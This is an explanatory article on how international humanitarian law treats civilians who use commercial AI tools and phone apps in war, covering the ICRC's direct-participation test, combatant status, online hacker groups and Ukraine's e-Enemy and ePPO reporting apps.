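# Civilians Who Use Commercial AI Tools in Armed Conflict, and Their Legal Status

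## Civilians, combatants and the tools volunteers use

Civilians have helped their own side's armies for centuries, and in recent wars many have done so with phones and laptops. They report enemy vehicles through apps that governments provide, join online groups that hack the other side, and spread propaganda. Commercial AI tools can now help with most of this work. Here, the term means AI products or models that the public or ordinary customers can obtain, as opposed to those a company builds for a single armed force. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare, determines whether civilians who help in this way keep their civilian protection.

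The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets IHL. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) describes an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and uses a mobile phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. It concludes that she would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, which means that the enemy could lawfully attack her. The ICRC's interpretations carry weight, but they bind no state. With a current phone, she could photograph a row of parked trucks, use a commercial AI model to identify the type of truck and the street, and forward the answer to the air force. The legal questions are whether the enemy may shoot her, whether a court may later jail her, and whether her use of the model affects either answer.

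Whether she lost her protection depends on what she did, how directly it led to a specific harm, and whether she did it to help one side against the other. Her use of the model makes no difference in itself, and she would be in the same position if she had recognised the trucks from a book. If she had sent the same answer to her sister to help her take another road home, she would have kept her protection. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, makes this point about civilians who share military information to warn their families, because they cause no harm of the relevant kind and do not act for a side.

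### When the law of war applies

IHL applies when an armed conflict exists in fact, even if governments have not declared war or deny being at war. No central authority decides whether a conflict exists. The parties classify their own conflict, and the ICRC reaches its own view using the method it sets out in *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024).

IHL binds the invader and the invaded equally, so a volunteer who helps a country defend itself has the same legal status as one who helps the country attacking it. A separate body of law, which rests mainly on the Charter of the United Nations, governs whether a state may use force at all.

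The law distinguishes wars between states (international armed conflicts) from wars in which at least one party is an armed group (non-international armed conflicts). Even a minor skirmish between two armies is enough to start a war between states, and so is an attack to which the other state never responds. Private people acting on their own, such as a lone hacker, cannot start one. It is unsettled whether a state could start one with a cyber operation that only disables computers and causes no physical damage.

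The threshold for armed conflict is higher where armed groups are involved. Since the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided *Tadić* in 1995, lawyers have asked whether the group is organised and whether the violence is intense enough. Signs of organisation include a command structure and the ability to plan operations and take a common position in negotiations. Judges assess intensity by factors such as the number of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of civilians who have fled. A single attack will almost never be enough. Riots and banditry fall below the threshold and are handled through ordinary criminal law and policing.

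A war that appears to be between a government and rebels can turn out to be a war between states. The ICRC explains that this happens when another state has overall control of the rebels, meaning that it helps plan their military activity as well as paying and equipping them. A volunteer who joins a rebel group may therefore be in a different kind of war than she thinks.

Most armed conflicts today involve armed groups. On the ICRC's *Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog*, its legal advisers put the number of conflicts in 2024 at over 120, involving more than 60 states and 120 armed groups. They noted that the number of non-international conflicts had tripled since the turn of the millennium.

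Different treaties cover wars between states and wars that involve an armed group. Every state has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, most of whose rules concern wars between states. Article 3, which is common to all four, sets minimum rules for every war that involves an armed group. Additional Protocol I of 1977 covers wars between states. Additional Protocol II, from the same year, covers a war with an armed group only if a government's own forces are fighting the group, the group holds enough territory to sustain military operations, and the state has joined the treaty. Customary law, meaning rules that are binding because states follow them out of a sense of legal obligation, fills much of the remaining gap, and the ICRC notes that the law for wars with armed groups has moved closer to the law for wars between states.

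A volunteer can hack a military network, or search satellite pictures for an army, from a country at peace. IHL still binds her if her acts are associated with the conflict. An attack on her there would also have to respect the UN Charter's strict limits on using force in another state's territory, so losing her protection under IHL would not by itself make her a lawful target.

### What each status brings

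In a war between states, the members of a party's armed forces are combatants, apart from medical and religious personnel. Combatants have a legal right to fight. Their status depends on membership rather than on their job, so an army cook is a combatant. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a few related categories. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.

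One of those related categories is the *levée en masse*, in which inhabitants of territory that the enemy has not yet occupied spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invasion. The law gives them the rights of combatants even though nobody has organised them. But they must carry their arms openly and resist the invaders as they approach, so the category is hard to apply to a volunteer who sends in reports from home, and harder still if she is abroad.

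The main rule on civilians appears in both 1977 treaties, which the ICRC publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and Article 13(3) of Additional Protocol II repeats the phrase. Neither treaty defines direct participation, so the ICRC proposed a three-part test that looks at the harm, its cause and its connection to the conflict.

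The protection is against deliberate attack and does not guarantee safety. A civilian who works beside an ammunition depot may die in a lawful strike on the depot, provided the attacker did not expect civilian losses out of proportion to the military gain.

The table sets out what follows from each status.

| Person | May the enemy attack? | What happens on capture | May a court punish the fighting itself? |
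|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant in a war between states | Yes, until surrender or incapacity | Prisoner of war until active hostilities end | No, only violations such as war crimes |
| Civilian who takes no direct part | No | Civilian; the enemy may intern her only for pressing security reasons | There is none to punish, though national law may forbid other help to the enemy |
| Civilian who takes a direct part | Yes, for as long as the act lasts | Usually no prisoner-of-war status; humane treatment and fair trial | Yes, under national law |
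| Fighter for an armed group in a non-international conflict | Yes, for as long as the fighting role lasts, in the ICRC's view | No prisoner-of-war status; humane treatment and fair trial | Yes, under national law |

Volunteers are most likely to overlook the last column. If a soldier kills an enemy soldier in battle, the enemy's courts cannot try him for murder. Lawyers call this combatant immunity, or the combatant's privilege. A civilian who does the same thing has no such immunity, even if she obeys every rule of IHL. The ICRC lists treason, arson and murder among the charges she might face. Under Additional Protocol II, governments must try to grant the broadest possible amnesty to those who took part once a conflict has ended, but they only have to try, so volunteers cannot count on an amnesty.

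Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention, reproduced in *Article 4 Prisoners of War* by the Lieber Institute at West Point, extends prisoner-of-war status to civilians who accompany the armed forces with their authorisation, such as supply contractors and war correspondents. The status entitles them to decent treatment in captivity but does not make them combatants, so they too can face trial if they fight. Under Article 45 of Additional Protocol I, a captured volunteer who claims prisoner-of-war status keeps it until a competent tribunal has decided her case.

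Governments have sometimes described people who fight without combatant status as "unlawful combatants", a third category with the protections of neither soldiers nor civilians. They argue that people who ignore the conditions for a status should not end up better off than people who meet them. The ICRC's online casebook rejects this category because the treaties define civilians as everyone who is not in the other categories, which leaves no room for a third. The category would also let a detaining power avoid necessary investigation. A soldier's membership in the armed forces is easy to establish and rarely denied, but finding out what a volunteer has done, and what she may do next, requires looking at each case individually. A category with almost no rules would let the detaining power skip that work. The text of Additional Protocol I supports the casebook's position, and the ICRC is firm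 that everyone detained in connection with an armed conflict must be treated humanely, whatever the label.

### Neither forbidden nor licensed

Greipl and colleagues set out the view, now accepted by most lawyers, that IHL neither prohibits adult civilians from fighting nor gives them permission to fight. It leaves the matter to national law, so a volunteer's own country may honour her for an act that the enemy's courts treat as a serious crime. Some authorities have held that civilians are forbidden to fight. A United States Air Force pamphlet of 1976 referred to an obligation on civilians not to take a direct part in hostilities, and the British military lawyer Anthony Rogers wrote that civilians who do so violate the law of war.

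Children are the exception, because the parties must not let them take part in hostilities and must take all feasible measures to prevent it. Greipl and colleagues think this may require a warring party to restrict children's access to some digital tools, since children can also use an app that lets anyone report a tank.

Losing protection is also different from being punished, because it follows from military necessity. The soldier who fires at the woman in the restaurant need only think that she is at that moment part of an attack on his side, not that she has done anything wrong. Her protection returns when she stops, without any trial or pardon, though a prosecutor may still charge her for what she did. The ICRC adds that while she is a lawful target, the enemy should use no more force than it needs. If the enemy firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to walk into the restaurant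 and arrest her instead of shooting her.

Volunteers must obey IHL. The tribunals that followed the Second World War, and later those for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, held that civilians can commit war crimes, because a war crime depends on the act and its connection to the conflict. A volunteer who directs an attack at civilians violates IHL just as a soldier would. She may also commit perfidy if she hides among civilians in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy by inviting his trust in a protected status and betraying it. According to Greipl and colleagues, even when a cyber operation is not an "attack" in the legal sense, IHL prohibits aiming it at civilian objects and gives hospitals and humanitarian work additional protection.

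### When a group of volunteers becomes a fighting force

Many volunteers work in groups, and belonging to a group can change their legal status. This happens most simply when a state takes the group into its armed forces. Each state decides by its own law who belongs to its forces, so a government could enrol a hacker group and make its members combatants.

Groups that a state has not enrolled can qualify under Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention. The group must belong to a party to the conflict, and it must satisfy four conditions:

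- a commander who is responsible for his subordinates leads it;
- its members wear a fixed sign that others can recognise at a distance;
- they carry their arms openly;
- they conduct their operations according to the laws and customs of war.

According to the ICRC, a group can belong to a party without a contract if it fights on the party's behalf and with its agreement, which may be tacit. Under the ICRC's casebook, a government's failure to reject the group's claim to be fighting for it would also be enough, as long as the group is armed and actually fighting. Additional Protocol I simplifies the requirements for the group to a command responsible to the party and an internal disciplinary system that enforces IHL, though each member must still distinguish himself from civilians when attacking. The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not.

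An online group will find nearly all of these conditions hard to meet. Greipl and colleagues accept that a decentralised command structure may be enough, and that a digital headquarters, a code of conduct or central recruitment can help show that the group is organised. Discipline is harder. The group needs clear rules and sanctions that it can actually impose, but a group whose members have never met can do little more than criticise members or remove them from the chat. Greipl and colleagues report doubts about whether such social sanctions amount to a disciplinary system. The conditions about signs and arms fit an online group even less well. It is not obvious what would count as a sign visible at a distance when the target sees only network traffic.

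In the ICRC's reading, the four conditions govern what happens after capture. A group that fights for a state and has enough military organisation belongs to that state's armed forces whether or not its members wear a sign. If the group fails the conditions, the enemy may attack its members as it would soldiers and also prosecute them as if they were civilians. Most online groups are too loosely organised for this to apply. Their members therefore lack prisoner-of-war status but remain civilians, whom the enemy may attack only during a particular act of direct participation.

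The same logic applies to wars with armed groups, except that nobody in them has combatant immunity beyond what national law gives the government's own soldiers. A well-organised hacker group could become a party to such a war by joining an existing one in support of a side or, in theory, through cyber operations alone. Costa Rica, France, Germany and Ireland have all declined to rule out a war fought only through cyber operations. Greipl and colleagues think groups that exist only online are unlikely to be organised enough to become a party in either way. Joining an armed group's wider movement does not make a person one of its fighters. In the ICRC's view, that requires a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists who do nothing more remain civilians.

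### The tools

The products that volunteers can use fall into a few kinds, and the boundaries between them are blurring.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text. A volunteer can use one to translate an intercepted message, summarise a few hundred social media posts, write computer code or draft a leaflet. Many of these models can also describe a photograph, read the road signs in it, suggest what type of vehicle it shows, and use the buildings and vegetation to estimate where it was taken. Their answers can be wrong even when worded confidently, which matters when an answer is used as a set of coordinates.

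Face search software turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces in a large collection of photographs, often gathered from the web. It returns the closest matches, ranked by similarity, with links to where they appeared. The top match may be the soldier in the original picture or a stranger who looks like him.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each reply, an agent can open web pages, run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, with the user perhaps checking in an hour later. A hacker can hand an agent a whole job, whereas a chatbot would help with parts of it.

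Finally, some ordinary apps contain AI, such as mapping apps, photo editors and apps for reporting aircraft, and users may not know which parts rely on it. This matters less legally than it might seem, because Greipl and colleagues conclude that merely installing an app that can report military activity or support a hacking group is not direct participation, whatever the app does in the background. The legal assessment depends on how the person uses the app. Greipl and colleagues also warn that soldiers who see a civilian filming them with a phone must not assume that the pictures are going to the enemy.

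Any of these tools may rely on a hosted model or an open-weight one. A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider, the company that develops or hosts it, so the provider can record requests, refuse to answer them or close the account, and a volunteer needs an internet connection to use it. Anybody can download the files of an open-weight model. A volunteer can run it offline on their own machine, where its developer can neither see the requests nor switch it off. Developers often train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with some skill can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The larger open-weight models need more computing power than a laptop has, so people often use them through a company that runs them as a service. That company can see and refuse requests as the provider of any other hosted model can.

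## The test for direct participation in hostilities

Lawyers who ask whether a volunteer has lost her protection usually start from the three-part test in the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance*.

Before 2009, states and courts worked mostly from examples. Britain's 2004 military manual treated civilians who man an anti-aircraft gun or sabotage a military installation as direct participants, but not those who work in a munitions factory or drive a military transport vehicle. In *Strugar* (2008), the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew up a longer list, which classed sending military information for a belligerent's immediate use as direct participation and merely gathering and passing on military information as indirect. The law professor Michael Schmitt wrote in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) that this reliance on examples came close to "know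 it when you see it".

Examples give little guidance on cases they don't cover. When the ICRC first assembled experts in 2003, they quickly agreed that a civilian who attacks soldiers takes a direct part and that a civilian who works in a canteen does not. They disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Everyone accepted that the enemy could attack the truck. Some thought it could also attack the driver, even when he was away from the truck, while others thought he kept full civilian protection. The experts needed criteria, and the ICRC eventually proposed the three-part test.

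### The three parts

The test applies to one specific act at a time, and the act must satisfy all three parts.

An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, however slightly. Examples include clearing the enemy's mines, interfering with a military computer network, and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. The harm need not occur, so a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses has still taken a direct part. Refusing to act as a lookout does not meet the threshold, whatever the civilian's reasons.

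Under the ICRC's test, an act that does no military harm counts as direct participation only if it causes death, injury or destruction. Shelling a village qualifies. Cutting off a town's electricity or water, or manipulating its computer networks, does not qualify unless it also harms the enemy's military. Such acts may still violate IHL, but the people who commit them do not lose their protection from attack. Schmitt would also include any harmful act against civilians that is part of a party's war strategy or clearly relates to the fighting, such as deportation or hostage-taking.

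The direct causation requirement distinguishes fighting from the much larger body of work that makes fighting possible. The ICRC takes "direct" to mean that the act causes the harm in one causal step. It rejected looser standards, such as "materially facilitating harm", because they would cover the entire war effort and strip large parts of the population of their protection.

Whether an act causes harm directly does not depend on how much it matters to the outcome. An army cannot fight without ammunition, yet the people who make it cause harm only indirectly. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without him. An unbroken chain of events between the act and the harm is not enough. In the ICRC's view, a person who plants a roadside bomb directly causes the explosion, but a person who assembles it in a workshop does not. Distance and delay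 matter little. A civilian who attacks a military network from another continent causes the harm directly, while a cook who feeds soldiers under fire does not.

Taken literally, the one-step rule would cover hardly anyone in a modern military operation except the person who fires the weapon. The ICRC therefore also counts an act that is an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" which directly causes the harm.

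Belligerent nexus requires that the act be designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. A thief who steals army equipment for private use harms the army, but not in support of another party. Refugees who clog a road keep their protection even if they delay an advancing column, whereas civilians who block the same road to cover a rebel retreat may lose theirs. People who use necessary force against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering also keep their protection, because otherwise an unlawful attack would become lawful as soon as its victims resisted.

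The ICRC judges the nexus by the purpose of the act or operation, as others can reasonably perceive it, so a person's private motives seldom matter. Civilians forced to take part may lose protection, and so may children. The main exception is people who are completely unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that his truck carries a remote-controlled bomb.

### A drone strike, person by person

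The ICRC illustrates the integral-part rule with a drone strike. Specialists fly the drone, someone illuminates the target, an aircraft crew collects data, others control the missiles, radio operators relay orders and a commander oversees them all. Suppose they are all civilians and the target is an enemy tank. The strike is likely to destroy the tank, which meets the threshold of harm. Only a few of them, such as those who control the missiles, cause that harm in one step. The rest satisfy direct causation because their work is an integral part of the strike. The strike supports one side against the other, so everyone meets the belligerent nexus requirement, even a radio operator who took the job for the pay. The enemy may attack any of them while they are doing this work.

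Many other people contributed to the same strike. Engineers designed the drone, factory workers built it, donors paid for it and an instructor taught the pilots to fly. The ICRC considers none of them direct participants because they built up the capacity to do harm without directly causing it. It treats political propaganda for the war the same way. The instructor would be participating directly if she trained the pilots for one predetermined attack.

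The same distinction applies to ammunition drivers. A driver who delivers shells to a gun that is firing at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who carries them from a factory to a port does not. The enemy may still attack the second driver's truck, but it must count his probable death as a civilian loss when it decides whether the attack is proportionate.

| Person | Harm of the required kind? | Direct cause? | For one side, against another? | Direct participation? |
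|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the missile | Yes | Yes, in one step | Yes | Yes |
| Collects data for the strike | Yes | Yes, as an integral part of it | Yes | Yes |
| Built the drone in a factory | Yes, eventually | No | Yes | No |
| Gave money to buy drones | Yes, eventually | No | Yes | No |
| Steals the drone to sell it | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The test looks at what a civilian does, whatever tool she uses. A civilian who runs the drone's video through a commercial AI model and sends the tank's position to the people controlling the missile takes a direct part in hostilities, as the aircraft crew that collects data does, because she is doing the same work. If she uses the same model to speed up the factory's assembly line, she is in the same position as a factory worker.

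A tool can still change the facts to which the test applies. A model that identifies where a photograph was taken within seconds makes it easier for an untrained person to give an attacking force information it can use immediately. Software can also hide the purpose of people's work from them. On the ICRC's reasoning, someone who labels pictures of vehicles in an app without knowing that the labels guide air strikes would keep her protection from attack, like a driver who does not know he is carrying a bomb.

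### How long the loss of protection lasts

Civilians lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part, so it matters when an act begins and ends. The ICRC counts preparation for a specific hostile act as direct participation. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack therefore qualifies, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew chooses the target in flight, but moving bombs to a storehouse for unspecified future use does not.

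Travel to and from the act also counts as direct participation. The travel begins when the person physically sets out to carry out the operation and ends when she has separated herself from it, for instance by hiding her weapon and going back to other activities.

Because a volunteer with a laptop does not travel to carry out an act, her participation lasts only during the act and the preparation that belongs to it, which may take only minutes. The period is harder to determine when a program takes effect hours after she launches it. Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that she may lose protection at launch. Many lawyers would limit the loss to the time during which she controls the program's deployment or effects. On that view, a person who supervises an AI agent and can stop or redirect it might remain a lawful target for as long as it runs, even if she checks the screen once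 an hour.

The most bitter dispute over when civilians lose protection concerns people who take part repeatedly. A man who plants a bomb on Monday, farms on Tuesday and plants another bomb on Wednesday loses his protection, regains it and loses it again. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it as an integral part of IHL. It argues that nobody can reliably predict a civilian's conduct from his past acts. If protection did not return between attacks, soldiers would have to judge whether a man who is not fighting has fought persistently and means to fight again, and their mistakes would kill civilians. The authorities can still arrest the man on Tuesday, and they may use force under the rules of policing and self-defence. The ICRC concedes that the rule makes an army's response harder, but considers this acceptable while the participation is spontaneous, unorganised or sporadic.

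Israel's Supreme Court took a stricter view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. In a passage that the ICRC reproduces, the court held that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them loses his immunity from attack for the whole chain, because each rest is only preparation for the next act. The ICRC reaches a similar result for many organised fighters through a different category, the continuous combat function.

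This function covers preparing and commanding hostile acts as well as carrying them out. In the ICRC's view, a person who has it is no longer a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time until he gives it up. Without this category, all members of armed groups would be civilians, whom a government could attack only while they were taking part in hostilities, even though they could attack its soldiers at any time. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can acquire the function before his first attack. He can lose it without any announcement, by leaving the group for good or moving permanently to political or administrative work.

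The ICRC excludes from this category people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons for an armed group outside specific operations, and people who gather non-tactical intelligence. An insurgent group's bomb-maker may therefore count as a civilian, although an army cook is a combatant. Krebsbach (2017), a US military lawyer writing in a personal capacity, objects in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC limits direct participation to work resembling that of an army's combat troops, while an enemy may also attack the army's support troops at any time. The ICRC answers that states enrol their soldiers formally and put them in uniform, whereas ties to an armed group may rest on family, clan or coercion. Soldiers who targeted people on the basis of such ties would often make mistakes.

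A volunteer who picked targets online for an armed group every evening could acquire a continuous combat function, and would then be a lawful target during the day as well.

### When soldiers are in doubt

Soldiers often cannot tell what a civilian with a phone or laptop is doing. According to the ICRC, they must take all feasible precautions to find out and, if doubt remains, must presume that the civilian is protected from direct attack. How certain they must be depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision would do to them or to civilians, but they do not need the certainty required in a criminal court.

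Schmitt would resolve grey areas in favour of finding direct participation. He argues that soldiers will not respect a law that gives immunity to people closely involved in fighting them, and that a broad rule gives civilians a reason to stay away from the war. He adds that a civilian on the border between direct and indirect participation is there by choice and should bear the risk. Israel's Supreme Court quoted part of this argument in 2006.

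Schmitt's argument works best when soldiers know what a person did and lawyers disagree about whether it counts as direct participation. Even then it has a weakness, since he accepts that people whom an army has forced to fight can be direct participants. It works badly when soldiers do not know what the person is doing. The woman typing in the restaurant may be writing to her sister, in which case she has chosen nothing that could justify the risk. When people are using phones and laptops, the doubt will usually be about what they are doing, which strengthens the case for the ICRC's presumption.

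The presumption has gained acceptance among states. The ICRC extends the rule of Additional Protocol I on doubtful civilian status to doubt about what a civilian is doing, though Schmitt objects that it offers no legal basis for the extension. Britain accepts the treaty rule only for "substantial" doubt and subject to a commander's duty to protect his forces. The US Department of Defense used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, and argued that it could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military targets apart from civilians. In July 2023 the department changed its *Law of War Manual* to accept a presumption for both people and objects. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* explains that the department added many qualifications to keep the presumption workable. The department also declared that the new rule reflects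 its view of customary law, so the change is more than internal policy.

### Whether the test is too narrow

Schmitt regards the three parts as the most satisfactory portion of the *Guidance* and places their faults "at the margins". Nearly all the faults he finds require armies to spare people he thinks they should be free to attack. Alongside him in the same journal, Kenneth Watkin criticised the *Guidance* on armed groups, Bill Boothby on duration and Hays Parks on the limits to force. Nils Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who wrote the *Guidance*, answered all four in *Keeping the Balance Between Military Necessity and Humanity* (2010). Much of the answer to Schmitt is already in the reasoning of the *Guidance*.

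Schmitt's most general complaint is that the test counts only harm to one side and ignores help to the other. He gives the example of civilians who repair a battle-damaged runway at a forward airfield, which strengthens their own side far more visibly than it weakens the enemy. He would count any act that directly improves a party's military capacity and rely on the causal requirement to keep the category from growing too large.

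The ICRC responds that nearly everything a society does in wartime helps its army, and that hostilities consist of injuring the enemy. The two positions are close when the repair is part of a particular planned air raid, because the ICRC can treat it as preparation for that raid. They differ when the repair only makes future raids possible. Much of what volunteers do with AI tools is in this disputed category, such as translating equipment manuals or writing software that schedules an army's truck repairs.

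Schmitt also criticises the requirement that harm follow in one causal step. He points out that battlefield intelligence plainly counts as direct participation, although others must usually combine it with further reports, analyse it and send it on before anyone can act on it. His objection is valid against the phrase "one causal step" but does little to weaken the ICRC's test, which covers such intelligence through the integral-part rule. Schmitt would use that rule alone and extend it to people who act on their own.

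Schmitt's proposal would make a real difference for bomb-makers. He argues that few states would hesitate to attack people assembling roadside bombs, since that may be the only chance to stop an attack. The experts were divided, but nearly all of those who had military experience or served governments involved in combat agreed with him. The ICRC accepts that preparing a weapon for a specific hostile act counts as direct participation, so the disagreement is about bombs meant for attacks that nobody has yet planned in detail. Schmitt thinks it is enough that an attack is nearly certain and will happen soon and nearby, while the ICRC requires a specific one. His standard is easier to apply from the air, because a drone crew can see a workshop but not whether its bombs are meant for a specific attack. But it also exposes more people to attack based on a guess about the future, which the ICRC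 set out to avoid.

The ICRC treats voluntary human shields who physically block a bridge against troops as possible direct participants. It considers those who sit on a bridge to deter an air strike protected, because they do not stop the bomb and only make it harder for the attacker to justify the civilian deaths. Schmitt finds this distinction backwards, since shields who deter an air strike may protect the bridge completely, while troops can carry away those who block it. The ICRC argues that shields can pose a legal obstacle only because everyone recognises their protection, but that protection is disputed. Israel's Supreme Court regards people who volunteer as shields out of support for a terrorist organisation as direct participants, and the US Navy's handbook allows commanders to treat voluntary shields as direct participants.

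Schmitt's smallest amendment concerns belligerent nexus. He would change "and" to "or" in the requirement that an act be "in support of a party to the conflict *and* to the detriment of another", so that it covers people who fight against both sides, as some Shia militias did in Iraq. The ICRC would treat such people as a party to a separate conflict if they are organised and violent enough, and would otherwise leave them to the police.

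### The American position

The United States is the most important state that does not accept the whole *Guidance*. Its *Law of War Manual* treats significant parts of it as inaccurate statements of customary law. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the manual is authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel, so it shapes what American forces do.

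The manual defines direct participation without a three-part test. Its definition includes acts that are an integral part of combat operations and acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain them. The second category covers much of the "benefit" that Schmitt wanted to count. Officers weigh considerations including the harm the act causes, its connection with the fighting, its military importance and whether it is traditionally a soldier's work. General support for the war effort does not qualify, but assembling a bomb close to the time or place of its use does. The manual also rejects the "revolving door", in which civilians who go in and out of the fighting regain protection each time they leave.

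The manual also takes a broader approach to armed groups. An officer may infer membership from a rank or a document, or from behaviour such as following the group's directions or travelling along its clandestine routes. The Reiss Center on Law and Security warns that this may expose people with only weak links to the group's military operations to detention or attack. It adds that some American allies stay closer to the ICRC's continuous combat function test, so two armies in one coalition can disagree about whether the same man is a target.

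Krebsbach defends the American approach, arguing that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. But under that approach, people cannot know in advance how an officer will weigh the considerations. A volunteer who writes truck-repair software for an army at war with the United States could be protected under the ICRC's test but not under the American one. The American presumption in cases of doubt would not necessarily protect her, since the officer might know exactly what she did and consider it direct participation.

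### What legal weight the *Guidance* has

The *Guidance* came out of five expert meetings that the ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law, held between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 participants. Schmitt's *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* lists government lawyers, military officers, academics and staff of non-governmental organisations among them. All attended in a private capacity, and they did not reach consensus. The ICRC's Assembly adopted the text in February 2009, and the ICRC takes sole responsibility for it. The ICRC states that only states or a competent court can give a binding interpretation of IHL. It also confines the document to the question of who may be attacked, so a judge deciding on a captured volunteer's detention or trial cannot simply borrow its conclusions.

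Although the *Guidance* is not binding, Greipl and colleagues note that international and domestic courts have cited it, states refer to it in military manuals and legal positions, and some UN bodies have relied on it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations, generally agrees with its three criteria. Schmitt edited that manual, which suggests that he objects more to how the ICRC applies the criteria than to the criteria themselves. The Lieber Institute's *Non-State Commentaries*, however, argues that states' views still decide what the law is, and that such texts do best when they try to influence those views. For a volunteer, the three criteria are the best available guide to her legal position, but the enemy's own manual may permit attacks on her in more circumstances.

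### The 2025 report on digital activities

The ICRC returned to the subject in November 2025, in the report it published with the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of IHL and human rights. The drafters were Anna Greipl, a research assistant at the Academy; Samit D'Cunha, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Laurent Gisel of the ICRC; and Marco Roscini, a law professor at the University of Westminster who had held the Academy's Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law. They did their own research and consulted experts, including at a meeting in Geneva. The 18 outside experts were mostly academics but included a Microsoft director and a Swiss foreign ministry official.

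The two institutions say that they are the report's sole authors and that its findings do not necessarily reflect the experts' consensus or individual views. Its publication does not mean that any state has endorsed it, and it offers only a "preliminary understanding" of the legal problems. The institutions conclude that civilians who carry out cyber and other digital activities in armed conflicts expose themselves to a significant risk of harm. Their more detailed findings concern hackers, people who report on armies by phone, the duties of states and the position of technology companies.

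They keep the 2009 test unchanged and have no separate rule for AI. However, the consultation exposed a difficulty with the test. Even slight interference with military operations can reach the threshold of harm, so a great many small digital acts might qualify. Some experts asked whether the ICRC should clarify which kinds of effect are enough.

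## Finding and reporting targets

Armies have long relied on civilians to tell them where the enemy is. In the Second World War, volunteers in Britain's Royal Observer Corps watched the sky for German aircraft and flying bombs. In Ukraine, civilians now report on the enemy with ordinary phones, and lawyers have used the Ukrainian tools as examples in debating when such reporting amounts to taking a direct part in hostilities.

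### From the phone to the gunner

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched e-Enemy in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. It is a chatbot only in that it guides the user through filing a report. Diia, the government app Ukrainians use to file tax returns and renew passports, confirms that the user is a Ukrainian citizen. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe’er and Vera, 2025) describes the rest of the process. The user uploads footage and states what it shows, such as Russian equipment, looting or violence against civilians. The chatbot adds the coordinates and sends everything to the government with the user's verified identity. The user receives a message saying that each shot sent to the bot "means one less enemy".

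Officials gather the reports on a map. Intelligence officials use it when they work on defence and counterstrikes, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy and defence. Before a report reaches a gunner, somebody has to judge what the picture shows, whether the vehicles are still there and whether they are worth attacking. Large numbers of reports make this easier. Early in the war, Russian armoured vehicles with missile launchers drove into a residential area in southern Ukraine, and "almost every apartment" on two streets sent a report, according to the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

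An attack can quickly follow a civilian's report. *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare* (Peperkamp, 2024) retells a case from the *Financial Times* in which a civilian reported a Russian convoy through another official chatbot, and Ukrainian forces attacked it half an hour later. But many reports have nothing to do with an attack. Ukraine's reporting tools also send footage to a database that the Prosecutor General's office set up, so that prosecutors can use it as evidence of war crimes.

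Ukrainians used e-Enemy most in the first year. Total reports reached 344,000 in the second half of 2022, according to Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports*. The total was more than 628,000 in late 2024, and Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army* puts the latest total at 663,000. In March 2025 Fedorov spoke of hundreds of messages a week, according to Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025). However, *Ukraine’s ‘eEnemy’ chatbot vital for gathering intel on Russian troops*, from the Polish broadcaster TVP World, gives a figure of hundreds a day. The totals fit the daily figure better, since they rose by more than 30,000 in under five months. TVP World adds that the government created the chatbot for people in occupied areas, where Russian soldiers can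 reach the person who sends a report.

ePPO, an air-defence app that Ukrainian programmers developed, puts reports in front of gunners almost at once. The user picks a type of object from a menu, such as a drone or a missile, points the phone at it and presses one button. The phone sends its own position and the direction in which it is pointing. According to a developer, the report appears within two to seven seconds on the maps of air-defence stations throughout Ukraine, whose crews use it to supplement their radar. The app helps most against drones and cruise missiles that fly too low for radar to follow well, but are loud enough for people on the ground to notice.

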